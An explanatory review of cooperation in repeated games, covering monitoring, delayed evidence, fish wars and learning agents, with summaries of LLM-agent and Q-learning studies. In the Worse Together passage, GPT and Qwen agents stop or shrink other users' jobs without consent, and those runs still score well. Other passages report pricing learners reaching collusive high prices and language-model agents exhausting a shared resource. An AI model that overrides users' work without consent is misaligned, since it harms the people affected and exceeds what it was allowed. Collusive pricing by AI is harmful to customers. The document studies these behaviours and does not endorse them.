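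| Periods between decisions | Cooperation without chat | Cooperation with chat | Chats that discussed leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 70% | 19% |
| 2 | 24% | 74% | 10% |
| 3 | 23% | 66% | 5% |

Without communication, cooperation was low at every interval, with no significant differences between them. A two-minute chat before each game roughly tripled cooperation, even at intervals where cooperation wasn't an equilibrium. With chat, cooperation was significantly higher with the two-period interval once the researchers adjusted for game length, since games happened to be longer in that condition. Pairs who played every period talked most about leniency, for instance by asking their partner not to blame them for a single low price. They seem to have recognised the problem identified in the theory.

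The interval had a much smaller effect than talking did. The experiment changed both how often people acted and how often they saw results, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of batched reports. Bigoni and colleagues propose an experiment that varies only the reports.

### When players see different evidence

In all these arrangements, the players know when a punishment begins because they see the same price or the same failed task. If each player sees only its own evidence, the monitoring is private. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the difficulty of such games to this lack of shared information.

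*Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring* (Bhaskar and van Damme, 1997) gives an example with two traders, one sending lychees and the other mangoes. Each can send good fruit or cheaper, low-quality fruit, and good fruit occasionally spoils on the way. Only the recipient sees what arrives. The traders deal with each other twice. In the second round, it is an equilibrium for both to send low-quality fruit. Not trading is also an equilibrium, but it leaves both worse off. They could therefore try to reward good fruit in the first round by trading in the second, and punish bad fruit by refusing to trade.

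The plan fails even if only 1% of shipments spoil. If a trader sends good fruit and receives bad, the shipment must have spoiled, because under the plan the partner also sent good fruit. There is a 99% chance that the partner received good fruit and is ready to trade again, so the trader does better to ignore the bad fruit and keep trading. But if neither trader will punish bad fruit, neither has a reason to send good fruit.

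Green and Porter's firms also know that nobody cheated, but they punish anyway because each firm knows the others saw the same low price and are about to raise their output. The trader who receives bad fruit expects the partner to carry on as normal, and so would be punishing alone.

One solution is for each trader to sometimes send bad fruit on purpose. Bad fruit is then real evidence against the partner, and a trader may be willing to act on it. Bhaskar and van Damme describe this as cooperation that requires defection. In their example it sustains only partial cooperation, and the loss doesn't disappear as spoilage becomes rarer. The traders can recover nearly all of it if both also see an unrelated random event, such as a lottery number, and use it to decide together when to forgive.

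One possible solution is to let the traders complain to each other, since both would know about a complaint. In 1994, Olivier Compte and, separately, Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima proved folk theorems for infinitely repeated games in which players announce what they saw. But an announcement helps only if the player has a reason to make it truthfully, and the fruit traders have no such reason. A complaint would end the trade and hurt the trader who makes it, and that trader believes the partner is innocent, so both keep quiet. By the same argument, complaints can't help in any fixed number of rounds.

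Coordination is easier if the players see nearly the same thing. Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, show that players can always coordinate in this case if their strategies depend only on a limited number of recent signs. Under grim trigger, a failure that only one player noticed would end cooperation for good, because that player would keep defecting and the other would eventually notice a failure and defect too. If both look back only ten rounds, the disagreement disappears from their records after ten rounds.

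Economists have since found equilibria in which players with private evidence cooperate without communicating, but these can depend on finely tuned strategies. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) considers strategies that remain an equilibrium for every sufficiently high discount factor, so players needn't know the exact value. If each player's private evidence is independent of the other's, the only such equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is for both players to defect in every round.

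### Reports with a random delay

Late reports can help even when they don't come in batches. Obara and Bhaskar (2019), in *Reputation and Information Lag*, study a firm that chooses high or low effort for each customer in turn. Low effort makes a bad product more likely, but high effort can also produce one. Each product's quality becomes public after a delay, which may be random. Customers buy only if they expect high effort.

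The firm's payoff is 1 a round if it works hard and customers buy, and it gains G by secretly saving effort. If products turn out badly with probability p after high effort and q after low effort, the best payoff for a patient enough firm is

1 − [1/(1 + E)] × G/(q/p − 1),

where E is the expected discounted wait for the first public report on any product. With no delay, E is 0, and this is the formula from the partnership game with π = 1. A longer expected wait lowers the cost of noise.

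With G = 0.5, p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, a very patient firm gets 0.5 if reports arrive at once and 0.75 if each arrives one round late, the same as with batches of two. The payoffs match because the players can treat late reports as batches. If every report is exactly N rounds late, they can divide the game into blocks of N + 1 rounds and assign the blocks alternately to two separate games. By the time they return to a game, they have all the reports on its previous block and can judge them together.

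Irregular delays are less useful. Suppose half the reports arrive immediately and half arrive two rounds late. The average delay is still one round, but the firm now gets about 0.71 instead of 0.75. The benefit lasts only until the first report arrives, and with random delays at least one report is likely to arrive early. Obara and Bhaskar prove in general that, for a patient enough firm, longer or more predictable delays allow a payoff at least as high. They assume that each report becomes public to all players at the same moment, so the result doesn't carry over to players who receive their own evidence at different times.

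## Dilemmas in which today's choice changes tomorrow's game

In all the games so far, every round offered the same payoffs. When agents share a resource, their choices in one round often change the payoffs in later ones. If two marketing programs degrade the mail server they share, for example, both face lower payoffs next month, and the threats that sustain cooperation in a fixed game may become less effective.

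### Responding to the state or to the other player

In a stochastic game, the players see the current state, such as a fish stock or the money left in a budget, and then move at the same time. The state and the moves determine the payoffs and the probability of each next state. Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in 1953. An ordinary repeated game is a stochastic game with only one state.

A Markov strategy depends only on the current state. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) defines it more generally as a strategy that depends only on past events that still affect payoffs. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, every player uses a Markov strategy, and no player can gain by changing strategy alone in any state. Applied economists often look only for these equilibria because they are simpler and give sharper predictions.

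Restricting players to Markov strategies, which depend only on the current state, usually removes reciprocity. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has one state, so a Markov player treats every round alike, and the only Markov perfect equilibrium is constant defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, point out that programs that learn video games from the screen have the same limitation. The current picture doesn't show how the partner behaved earlier, so a program without memory can't reward cooperation.

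Reciprocity is still possible if the state records what the players did. When players move in turn, for example, the state can be the other player's last move, which makes tit-for-tat a Markov strategy.

Players can also infer hidden moves from the state. In an example from *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues, 2011), only one player chooses at a time. That player can give both players 1, or give the other 3 and get nothing. Each player sees who chooses next but not what the other chose. With one set of probabilities, the turn passes 90% of the time after a selfish choice and 10% of the time after a generous one. Two generous players average 1.5 each, and two selfish ones get 1. Very patient players can get close to 1.5, because a turn that passes too often is evidence of selfishness. If the turn passed equally often after either choice, the only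 equilibrium would be for both players to choose selfishly.

### When patience is enough

Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, extended the folk theorem to stochastic games, showing that strategies with memory can sustain most of the outcomes that the Markov restriction rules out. The result requires that the feasible and individually rational payoffs not depend, in the long run, on the current state. Hörner and colleagues extended it to games with noisy public evidence, provided that the evidence and the next state together reveal enough about who deviated.

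The usual way to meet this requirement is irreducibility, which means that no single player can prevent the game from eventually reaching any of its states. This matters because punishment works only if the players can still hurt or reward each other later. Unlike in an ordinary repeated game, a defection in a stochastic game might remove that possibility by moving the players to a state from which they can't return. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, note that any single-round game can be written as the first period of a stochastic game that then stays in one final state. If nothing the players do in that state affects payoffs, patience can't help them.

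Games with a resource that can die out don't meet the folk theorem's condition. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) includes such a game. A defector takes twice as much as a cooperator, and the rest of the stock then regrows. Full cooperation keeps the stock at its maximum. Under the paper's growth formula, the stock shrinks to zero if a third or more of the players keep defecting, and a single round in which everyone defects permanently destroys a full stock. Cooperation may still be possible, since a collapse also hurts whoever caused it, but the folk theorem doesn't guarantee it.

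### Two countries and one stock of fish

Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, worked out what selfish players do when they share a resource that regrows. Two countries fish the same waters, and each one's payoff is the logarithm of its catch, so a 1% larger catch adds the same payoff whether the catch is small or large. The stock is measured as a fraction of its unfished level. If y is left after fishing, the next stock is yᵅ, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a quarter of the full stock regrows to half of it.

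If the countries leave 1% more fish, the next stock is α% larger, the one after that α²% larger, and so on. When each country catches a fixed share of the stock, its catches grow by the same percentages. In present value, leaving 1% more is therefore worth

αδ + (αδ)² + … = αδ/(1 − αδ)

times as much to a country as a 1% larger catch today. With α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, this is about 0.82.

A selfish country fishes until an extra fish is worth as much to it caught as left in the sea, which happens when the amount left is 0.82 times its own catch. A joint manager counts the future benefit to both countries, so it leaves 0.82 times their combined catch. Joint management therefore leaves a share αδ of the stock, or 45%, while two selfish countries leave αδ/(2 − αδ), or 29%. The gap widens with more countries. *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (2018) sets out a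 version for any number of countries, in which five selfish countries would leave 14% and joint management would still leave 45%.

The selfish outcome is a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each country responds to the size of the stock and ignores who reduced it. This gives overfishing a further advantage, because the other country catches less when the stock is smaller.

Countries can sustain cooperation in this model if they can respond to each other's past behaviour. *The Great Fish War* (1982), a working paper that borrowed the title, analysed retaliation as a way to enforce cooperation, and Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, studied strategies that depend on past behaviour. Suppose the countries follow the joint plan until one of them overfishes, and fish selfishly from then on. With δ = 0.9, a country that cheats does best by catching 40% of the stock in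 one round instead of 27.5%. Even after allowing for the smaller stock it leaves itself, its gain is equivalent to catching 11% more fish in that round. Its loss from the selfish fishing that follows is equivalent to catching 10% fewer fish in every later round. With α = 0.5, the threat of selfish fishing deters cheating if δ is at least about 0.55, so cooperation in the fish war doesn't need much more patience than in the standard prisoner's dilemma.

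### Overuse pays before it hurts

The threat works only if someone notices the overfishing. If growth follows the formula exactly, each country can work out the other's catch from the next round's stock. But a country that judges by its own catch may notice the harm late. The table sets the unfished stock at 100 tons and starts from the stock that joint management maintains. Under joint management, each country would catch 12.4 tons every round. In the table, both countries start fishing selfishly in round 1.

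| Round | Stock (tons) | Catch per country (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 36.1 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 32.4 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 30.7 | 10.9 |
| Long run | 29.0 | 10.3 |

When both countries overfish, they catch more than before for two rounds, although the stock has already fallen by a fifth in round 2. Their catches drop below the old level only two rounds after the overfishing that caused the decline. If only one country overfishes, the other's catch falls from 12.4 to 10.5 tons in the next round. In real waters, a poor breeding season could cause the same drop, so the evidence of overfishing is noisy as well as delayed.

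### Judging a partner by actions or by rewards

Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move, which makes little sense when a move is a step in a video game or a choice of how many tons of fish to catch. Lerer and Peysakhovich built a version for stochastic games called approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). Before meeting its partner, the program learns two policies by practising against itself. It learns a cooperative policy when each copy receives the sum of both players' rewards, and a selfish one when each copy receives only its own reward.

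During the real game, amTFT begins with the cooperative policy. After each move by the partner, it estimates how much the partner gained over the whole game compared with the cooperative move, assuming both cooperate afterwards. It adds up these gains, and when the total passes a threshold, it plays the selfish policy for k rounds and then returns to cooperation. It sets k just large enough that the partner loses more than it gained.

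With the standard payoffs and δ = 0.9, amTFT punishes a defection for two rounds, because the defector would lose slightly less from one round of punishment, as used by win-stay lose-shift, than it gained by defecting. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that without errors or noise, the partner's best plan is to cooperate if its loss from cooperation ending forever is greater than its largest possible gain from one defection divided by δ. For the standard prisoner's dilemma, this condition reduces to the patience threshold, δ > 0.5.

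amTFT measures what its partner gains, so the partner doesn't have to make exactly the moves amTFT would have made. In Coins, one of the two test games, players collect coins on a grid, and taking a coin of the partner's colour hurts the partner more than it helps the taker. A program that compared moves would punish a partner for walking to its own coin by an unexpected route, even though the partner had done nothing wrong. Lerer and Peysakhovich found this tolerance important in Coins and in a modified Atari game. But because amTFT counts only the partner's gains, a clumsy or spiteful partner can do damage without ever triggering punishment.

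amTFT also has to see what the partner does. Consequentialist conditional cooperation, from *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017), needs only the agent's own rewards. In its simplest form, the agent works out what it would earn on average if both cooperated and if it cooperated with a defector, and sets a threshold in between. It cooperates while its average reward so far is above the threshold and defects while it is below. With the standard payoffs, the two averages are 3 and 0, and the threshold might be 2. Against a permanent defector, the agent gets 0 in the first round and at most 1 afterwards, so it never cooperates again. If the partner returns to cooperation, the agent collects 5 a round until its average recovers, and then cooperates too.

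This works in the long run if average rewards reliably reflect the partner's behavior. They don't when harm is rare but severe. If a defection has a one in ten chance of reducing the other agent's reward by 30, instead of reducing it by 3 every time, a defector can look harmless for many rounds, while an agent that sees the action would detect the defection immediately. A long record of cooperation also slows the response. After 100 rounds with a reward of 3, a partner can defect for 50 rounds before the average drops to 2.

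Delayed harm is worse still, because rewards can rise at first when agents stop cooperating. In the fish war, two countries that both start to overfish earn more than the cooperative benchmark for two rounds, so neither would see a reason to react. If the resource can die out, the first low reward may come too late to save it.

### Language models that share a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on a shared resource that can be permanently depleted. In its simulation, GovSim, five copies of a model share a lake with up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, learn what everyone caught and discuss it. If at least 5 tons remain, the fish then double, up to 100 tons. Otherwise, the population collapses permanently. Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic for sheep grazing on a pasture and factories polluting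 a river. A run lasts at most twelve months.

Each agent can safely catch 10 tons a month, or 120 over the year. If everyone takes 11 instead, the lake's stock falls from 100 tons to 90, 70 and then 30, and collapses in the fourth month. Each agent gets more than the safe catch for three months but ends up with 39 tons in total. The table shows averages over five runs of each of the three scenarios.

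| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months | Average catch per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 32 |
| Eight others | 0% | 1.0–1.8 | 20–24 |

Most of the lowest-ranked models used up the whole resource in the first month, which self-interest alone doesn't explain. If the other four agents always take 10 tons a month, a selfish agent earns the most over the year by also taking 10 until the last month and then emptying the lake. Emptying it at once makes sense only for an agent that expects the others to do the same.

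Piatti and colleagues think most models failed because they couldn't foresee the effects of their catches. When asked to choose a catch on their own, the models picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time, and models that did better on this test kept the resource alive longer. The correlation is strong, but larger models tend to be better at everything, so it can't show that foresight was the cause. A hint about what would happen if everyone overfished kept the resource alive four months longer on average. But the hint also stated the exact limit, so the models no longer had to calculate it, which had been hard for them.

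Agents that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22% more than agents that could. When a newcomer that pursued only its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then took less after the others objected.

Later work has more often changed GovSim's rules than rerun it with better models. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives one agent the right to take everything left in the pool, and cites a 2025 study in which agents used a resource more sustainably when they explicitly considered future consequences. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) compares what agents take with two benchmarks: a planner who manages the resource for everyone, and players who use it without cooperating. These benchmarks correspond to the 45% and 29% in the fish war, and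 they make it possible to distinguish a group that fails from one whose resource couldn't have lasted anyway.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents in GovSim's fishery write rules as short programs and vote on them. The rules can fine members for large catches, move fish between them or expel someone. In the harshest version, the lake can't feed all five. The agents foresaw that removing members would save the rest of the group and readily drafted laws to do so, including laws that removed themselves, but they almost never passed them.

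### Failures without a defector

Agents can also misuse a shared resource because they think alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT agents chose between two roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, even though any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents from two other model families shifted the same way, but less completely. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people increasingly took the emptier road and averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents.

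Small differences between agents can break such a pattern. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents with eight jobs to complete on shared capacity. Groups of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 6.0 jobs on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent received a different number in its prompt and fell to 5.1 when all nine received the same number. These last two conditions used the same prompts and differed only in how the researchers distributed them, so the gain came from the variety within each group. One model, Haiku, made the same choice in every condition.

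*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies office work instead of games. It tests up to five recent models in 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs each, and compares a team of agents, one for each user, with a single coordinator that serves everyone. In three of the settings, researchers' agents share an overnight computing budget, programmers' agents compete to get code merged before a deadline, and patients' agents look for urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table gives results for two models as a percentage of the best possible outcome. The agents in these teams could message each other.

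| Setting | Opus 5, team | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Code merging | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic | 71 | 84 | 65 | 74 |

The computing budget is closest to the fish war, because tokens that one agent spends early are gone for everyone later. Teams that couldn't communicate reached only 7% and 2% of the optimum with this budget. Much of the shortfall came from agents that did nothing or spent tokens on jobs that never finished. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted at all fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a group can score well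 even when its agents do things that the affected users would object to.

These results are weak evidence about whether agents would cooperate under threat of retaliation, because better organisation closed much of the gap. Adding a coordinator, an agent that directs the others, improved results for computing-budget teams of every size. In the clinic, stricter instructions about booking raised Opus 5 teams to 95%, higher than with a coordinator. With the computing budget, even teams with a coordinator fell well short of the optimum, so conflict between users can't explain all of the loss.

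In the fourth setting, personal assistants placed a group order or booked a trip together, and the agents failed partly because they received information late. One user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the final order had been sent the request in 94% to 99% of completed team runs, but the message had reached its context before it ordered only 47% to 67% of the time. Teams honoured the request in 56% to 68% of runs when it arrived in time and in 19% to 36% when it didn't. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule. For Sonnet 5 teams, the figures were 62% and 30%.

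## Reinforcement learners in the prisoner's dilemma and in pricing

Grim trigger, tit-for-tat and amTFT are designed to punish defection. A reinforcement learner instead has to learn by trial and error that cooperation can increase its reward, often while the other player is learning too. Economists study such learners mainly because two sellers whose pricing programs learn to cooperate charge customers more.

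### How Q-learning works

A Q-learner keeps a table of values, Q(s, a), one for each action a in each state s. Each value estimates the total discounted payoff from taking action a now and the best-looking actions afterwards. If the learner remembers one round, the state is the pair of moves from that round, so the table has four rows, with a column each for cooperating and defecting.

In each round, the learner usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but sometimes it explores by choosing at random. It then receives a payoff, sees the new state s′, and updates the entry it has just used:

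new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [payoff + δ × highest Q in state s′]

The learning rate α determines how far the entry moves towards the new evidence. The discount factor δ is the weight on the new state's estimated value. If δ is 0, only the immediate payoff counts, and the learner learns that defection is best in every state. With a higher δ, cooperation can look better, but only if it leads to a more valuable state, which depends on how the other player reacts.

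Suppose a learner with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.9 plays with the standard payoffs. After a long run of mutual defection, it values every state at about 10, but its estimate for cooperating after mutual defection is still at the starting value of 12. It tries cooperating, the other player defects, and the learner gets 0. This outcome is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the estimate drops from 12 to 11.55. The other seven estimates don't change.

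Late payoffs don't necessarily disrupt this rule. If every payoff arrives one round late, the learner updates the value of its latest action using the payoff from the previous round. That payoff depends only on the previous round's moves, which are the current state, so it is the same whichever action the learner takes now. Against an opponent with a fixed strategy, the true difference in value between the two actions is multiplied by δ, and their order doesn't change. A two-round delay is more harmful, because a one-round memory no longer includes the moves that produced the payoff. Remembering two rounds would solve that problem, but the table would be four times as large.

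### Two learners at once

Q-learning eventually finds the best reply to a fixed strategy if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and lowers its learning rate at a suitable pace. When two Q-learners play each other, neither faces a fixed strategy, because both change their play as they learn. A learner's estimate of the value of defecting after mutual cooperation depends on how the other reacted the last time the learner tried it. If the other has since started to punish defection, that estimate stays too high until the learner defects again.

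A player who remembers only the previous round has 16 possible strategies, ignoring the opening move, so two such players have 256 possible pairs. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, list three strategies that can be an equilibrium when both players use them: always defecting, win-stay lose-shift, and a version of grim trigger. They prove that learners that never stop exploring don't settle permanently on any of these. If the learning rate is low enough, play keeps returning to a set of strategy pairs, some cooperative and some not.

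Many studies avoid this by gradually reducing exploration to zero. The learners' strategies then stop changing, but the final pair may not be an equilibrium.

### Learners compared with people

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of Q-learners with people in twelve versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers fixed T at 50, P at 25 and S at 12, and combined three values of R with four discount factors. They trained 1,000 pairs for each version. Each learner remembered only the previous round and explored less over time. Training ended when neither learner had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total. They then recorded another 1,000 rounds. The data on people came from earlier experiments and from a new one with 240 participants. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves.

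| δ | R = 32, learners | R = 32, people | R = 40, learners | R = 40, people | R = 48, learners | R = 48, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 21 | 3 | 45 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 19 | 0.4 | 60 | 31 | 68 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 36 | 39 | 80 | 66 | 89 |
| 0.95 | 38 | 52 | 55 | 83 | 60 | 88 |

People cooperated more in all twelve versions, and significantly more in eight. In the other four, the gap ranged from 14 to 41 percentage points, but each comparison had only six to eight independent groups of people.

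Both learners and people cooperated more when R or δ was higher, except that at R = 48, cooperation fell slightly in both groups when δ rose from 0.9 to 0.95.

The strategic-risk threshold δ* is about 0.82 for R = 32, 0.61 for R = 40 and 0.39 for R = 48. Learners never cooperated when δ was below the threshold, whereas people sometimes did. But a δ above the threshold did not guarantee that learners would cooperate. At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, they cooperated in fewer than one round in 200, while people cooperated in three out of five.

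### A learner trained on human play

The learner's behavior in Blonski and colleagues' 2024 experiment fits δ* much better. The payoffs put δ* at about 0.58, and the learner always cooperated in the first round when the continuation probability was 0.85 and never did when it was 0.4 or 0.55.

Each participant played ten games, against other people or against one of two programs. The first program, the imitator, picked a participant from the human games at random and repeated what that person had done in similar situations. The second, the optimizer, was a reinforcement learner trained to earn as much as possible against the imitator. It used a close relative of Q-learning, and its state included the first round's moves as well as the last round's. Participants knew which type of opponent they faced. The table shows how often they cooperated in the first round of a game, excluding their first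 three games.

| Continuation probability | Against people | Against the imitator | Against the optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 41% | 26% | 10% |
| 0.55 | 53% | 30% | 8% |
| 0.85 | 77% | 65% | 57% |

Blonski and colleagues' optimizer trained against fixed behaviour, much of it already cooperative, so it only had to find a good reply. Kasberger and colleagues' learners had to discover cooperation together from scratch. Blonski and colleagues also judged the optimizer by its opening moves, while Kasberger and colleagues counted every round. When δ was below δ*, learners in both studies failed to cooperate, although some people did.

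The optimizer's perfect match with δ* also depends partly on how the people it trained on played. The threshold assumes a 50% chance of meeting a cooperator. If the only strategies are grim trigger and always defecting, cooperating at a continuation probability of 0.55 is worthwhile with these payoffs only if at least 56% of opponents cooperate. In the human games, 53% opened with cooperation, so defecting was slightly better. Had 60% done so, cooperating would have been better by the same calculation, even though 0.55 is below δ*. Defecting was clearly better at 0.4, where the required share was 92%, and cooperating was clearly better at 0.85, where it was 14%.

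Training on human data didn't fully prepare the optimizer for people who knew they were playing a machine. At 0.85, participants averaged 87 points a round against it, while it averaged 56. People playing each other averaged 70. The optimizer had learned from people who believed their opponent was human and who cooperated more.

### Cooperating only after mutual defection

In Kasberger and colleagues' most cooperative games, with R of at least 40 and δ of at least 0.9, people mostly used variants of tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Learners with a one-round memory also learned tit-for-tat, as well as win-stay lose-shift, but almost never grim trigger. At R = 48, their most common strategy was what the researchers call win-shift lose-shift, which cooperates only after both players have defected, and 64% of learners used it at δ = 0.95.

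Two players with this strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. At R = 48, they get 48, 25, 48, 25 and so on. Either could get 50, 25, 50, 25 by always defecting, so the strategy isn't an equilibrium. It can still last because learners update only the entries they use. A learner's estimate for the state after a one-sided defection may date from a time when the other player always defected, which makes defecting look worse than it now is. Once exploration stops, nothing corrects this estimate.

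Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, show how learners can pass through this strategy before they fully cooperate. Their proof covers self-play, in which both players choose their moves from the same Q-table. It assumes that the players start by always defecting and have optimistic initial estimates of the value of cooperation.

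For example, suppose T = 4 instead of 5, the other payoffs are standard and δ = 0.9. Constant mutual defection is then worth 10 and constant mutual cooperation 30. Suppose also that the players' estimates of the value of cooperating start at 15 after mutual defection and 25 after mutual cooperation. Their estimates for defecting start slightly higher, so both players defect.

1. Each round of mutual defection lowers the estimate for defecting again, which moves towards 10. Once it falls below 15, both players try cooperating.
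2. After mutual cooperation they still prefer to defect, so they alternate between the two. This is win-shift lose-shift.
3. In the alternating pattern, defecting after mutual cooperation is worth only about 19.5, so the estimate for it keeps falling. Once it drops below 25, the players also cooperate after mutual cooperation. They now get 3 in every round, and the estimate for cooperating rises towards 30.

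The players have then learned win-stay lose-shift. Bertrand and colleagues prove this first for learners that never explore and then for learners that explore a little. They also observe cooperation in experiments with deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network.

The shared table makes the first step much easier, because both players switch to cooperation in the same round. A learner with its own table may switch alone, get S, and lower its estimate of the value of cooperation. Kasberger and colleagues' learners had separate tables, and the researchers think win-shift lose-shift arises when both learners happen to switch at about the same time. Many of those pairs seem to have stopped at the second step.

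The proof also needs win-stay lose-shift to be an equilibrium, so it doesn't apply to the standard payoffs.

### What more exploration changes

Meylahn and Schäfer ask which strategy learners use most of the time if they never stop exploring. Random moves constantly disturb the estimates, and a learner changes its strategy when the worse action in some state starts to look better. A strategy should therefore last longer if the smallest gap between the two actions, across all states, is large. With very little exploration, the smallest gap is larger for win-stay lose-shift than for constant defection if

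δ(R − P) − (T − R) > P − S.

The left side is a player's overall loss from defecting once on a partner who uses win-stay lose-shift. The right side is the loss from cooperating once with a constant defector. Dividing by R − P gives δ > g + l where, as in the formula for δ*, g is the gain from defecting on a cooperator and l is the loss from cooperating with a defector. The table compares this threshold with the earlier ones, and no player can meet a threshold of 1 or more.

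| Minimum δ for | Formula | Standard payoffs | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger to be an equilibrium | g/(1 + g) | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Grim trigger to be risk dominant (δ*) | (g + l)/(1 + g + l) | 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Win-stay lose-shift to be an equilibrium | g | 1 | 2.57 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Win-stay lose-shift to outlast defection | g + l | 1.5 | 4.43 | 1.53 | 0.65 |

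Learners that constantly explore therefore need much more favourable payoffs to cooperate than players who can reason about grim trigger. Meylahn and Schäfer tested the full formula, in which more exploration raises the last threshold, on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten runs of 200 million rounds for each. Grim trigger hardly ever appeared in these runs. The formula scored between 0.85 and 0.95 at predicting whether cooperation or defection would dominate, on a scale where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5.

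Kasberger and colleagues' results with more exploration mostly fit this picture. When they raised the expected number of random tries of each entry from 20 to 1,000 in one test at δ = 0.95, cooperation rose from 55% to 85% at R = 40 and from 60% to 91% at R = 48, slightly above the human rates. With a two-round memory, it reached 97% and 100%. But at R = 32, it fell from 38% to 8% for learners with a one-round memory, 92% of which always defected. Kasberger and colleagues describe win-stay lose-shift as an equilibrium in that game too, but under the payoffs in the table it isn't, because a defector gains 18 and loses only 7 a round later. Learners that explore enough should therefore abandon the strategy.

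In another test, exploration never fell below 5%, which puts Meylahn and Schäfer's threshold for R = 48 at about δ = 0.74. Learners cooperated 16% of the time at δ = 0.75, just above the threshold, and 84% and 92% at the two higher values of δ. But they also cooperated 74% of the time at R = 40 and δ = 0.95, where the formula predicts defection to dominate. Meylahn and Schäfer didn't test any δ above 0.85 because learners there often failed to reach a stable pattern even in 200 million rounds.

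Changing partners reduces cooperation. Kasberger and colleagues put learners in groups of ten and rematched them after each game, as experimenters do with people. Cooperation stayed below 10% except at δ = 0.95 with R of 40 or 48. Win-shift lose-shift disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation relied on grim trigger. Cooperation may have fallen because two learners need to try it at about the same time, and a learner that has just begun to cooperate will probably meet a partner that hasn't. Training also took longer in these groups, which may explain part of the difference.

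People in the same experiments needed only a few games to start cooperating. But they had a lifetime of practice, so the comparison doesn't show that people learn cooperation faster from scratch.

### High prices: punishment or unfinished learning?

Sellers face a similar dilemma when they set prices. Economists call it collusion when sellers keep prices high by punishing price cuts. According to Bertrand and colleagues, a third of Amazon's largest third-party sellers used pricing programs by 2015. They also describe a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which such programs raised profit margins only if several competitors used them.

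Two simulation studies made Q-learning central to this debate. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had sellers set prices at the same time, and Klein (2021), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, had them take turns. According to Kasberger and colleagues, Q-learners in both studies often learned to charge collusive prices. If one seller cut its price, average prices dropped and then gradually rose again, which looks like a temporary punishment, as in Green and Porter's cartel.

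Later work has questioned that reading. Meylahn and Schäfer cite studies by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, who identify fading exploration as a main cause of the high prices and argue that the apparent punishments may be by-products of learning. Q-learners with no memory can also end up cooperating, even though they can't punish anyone and their only equilibrium is constant defection.

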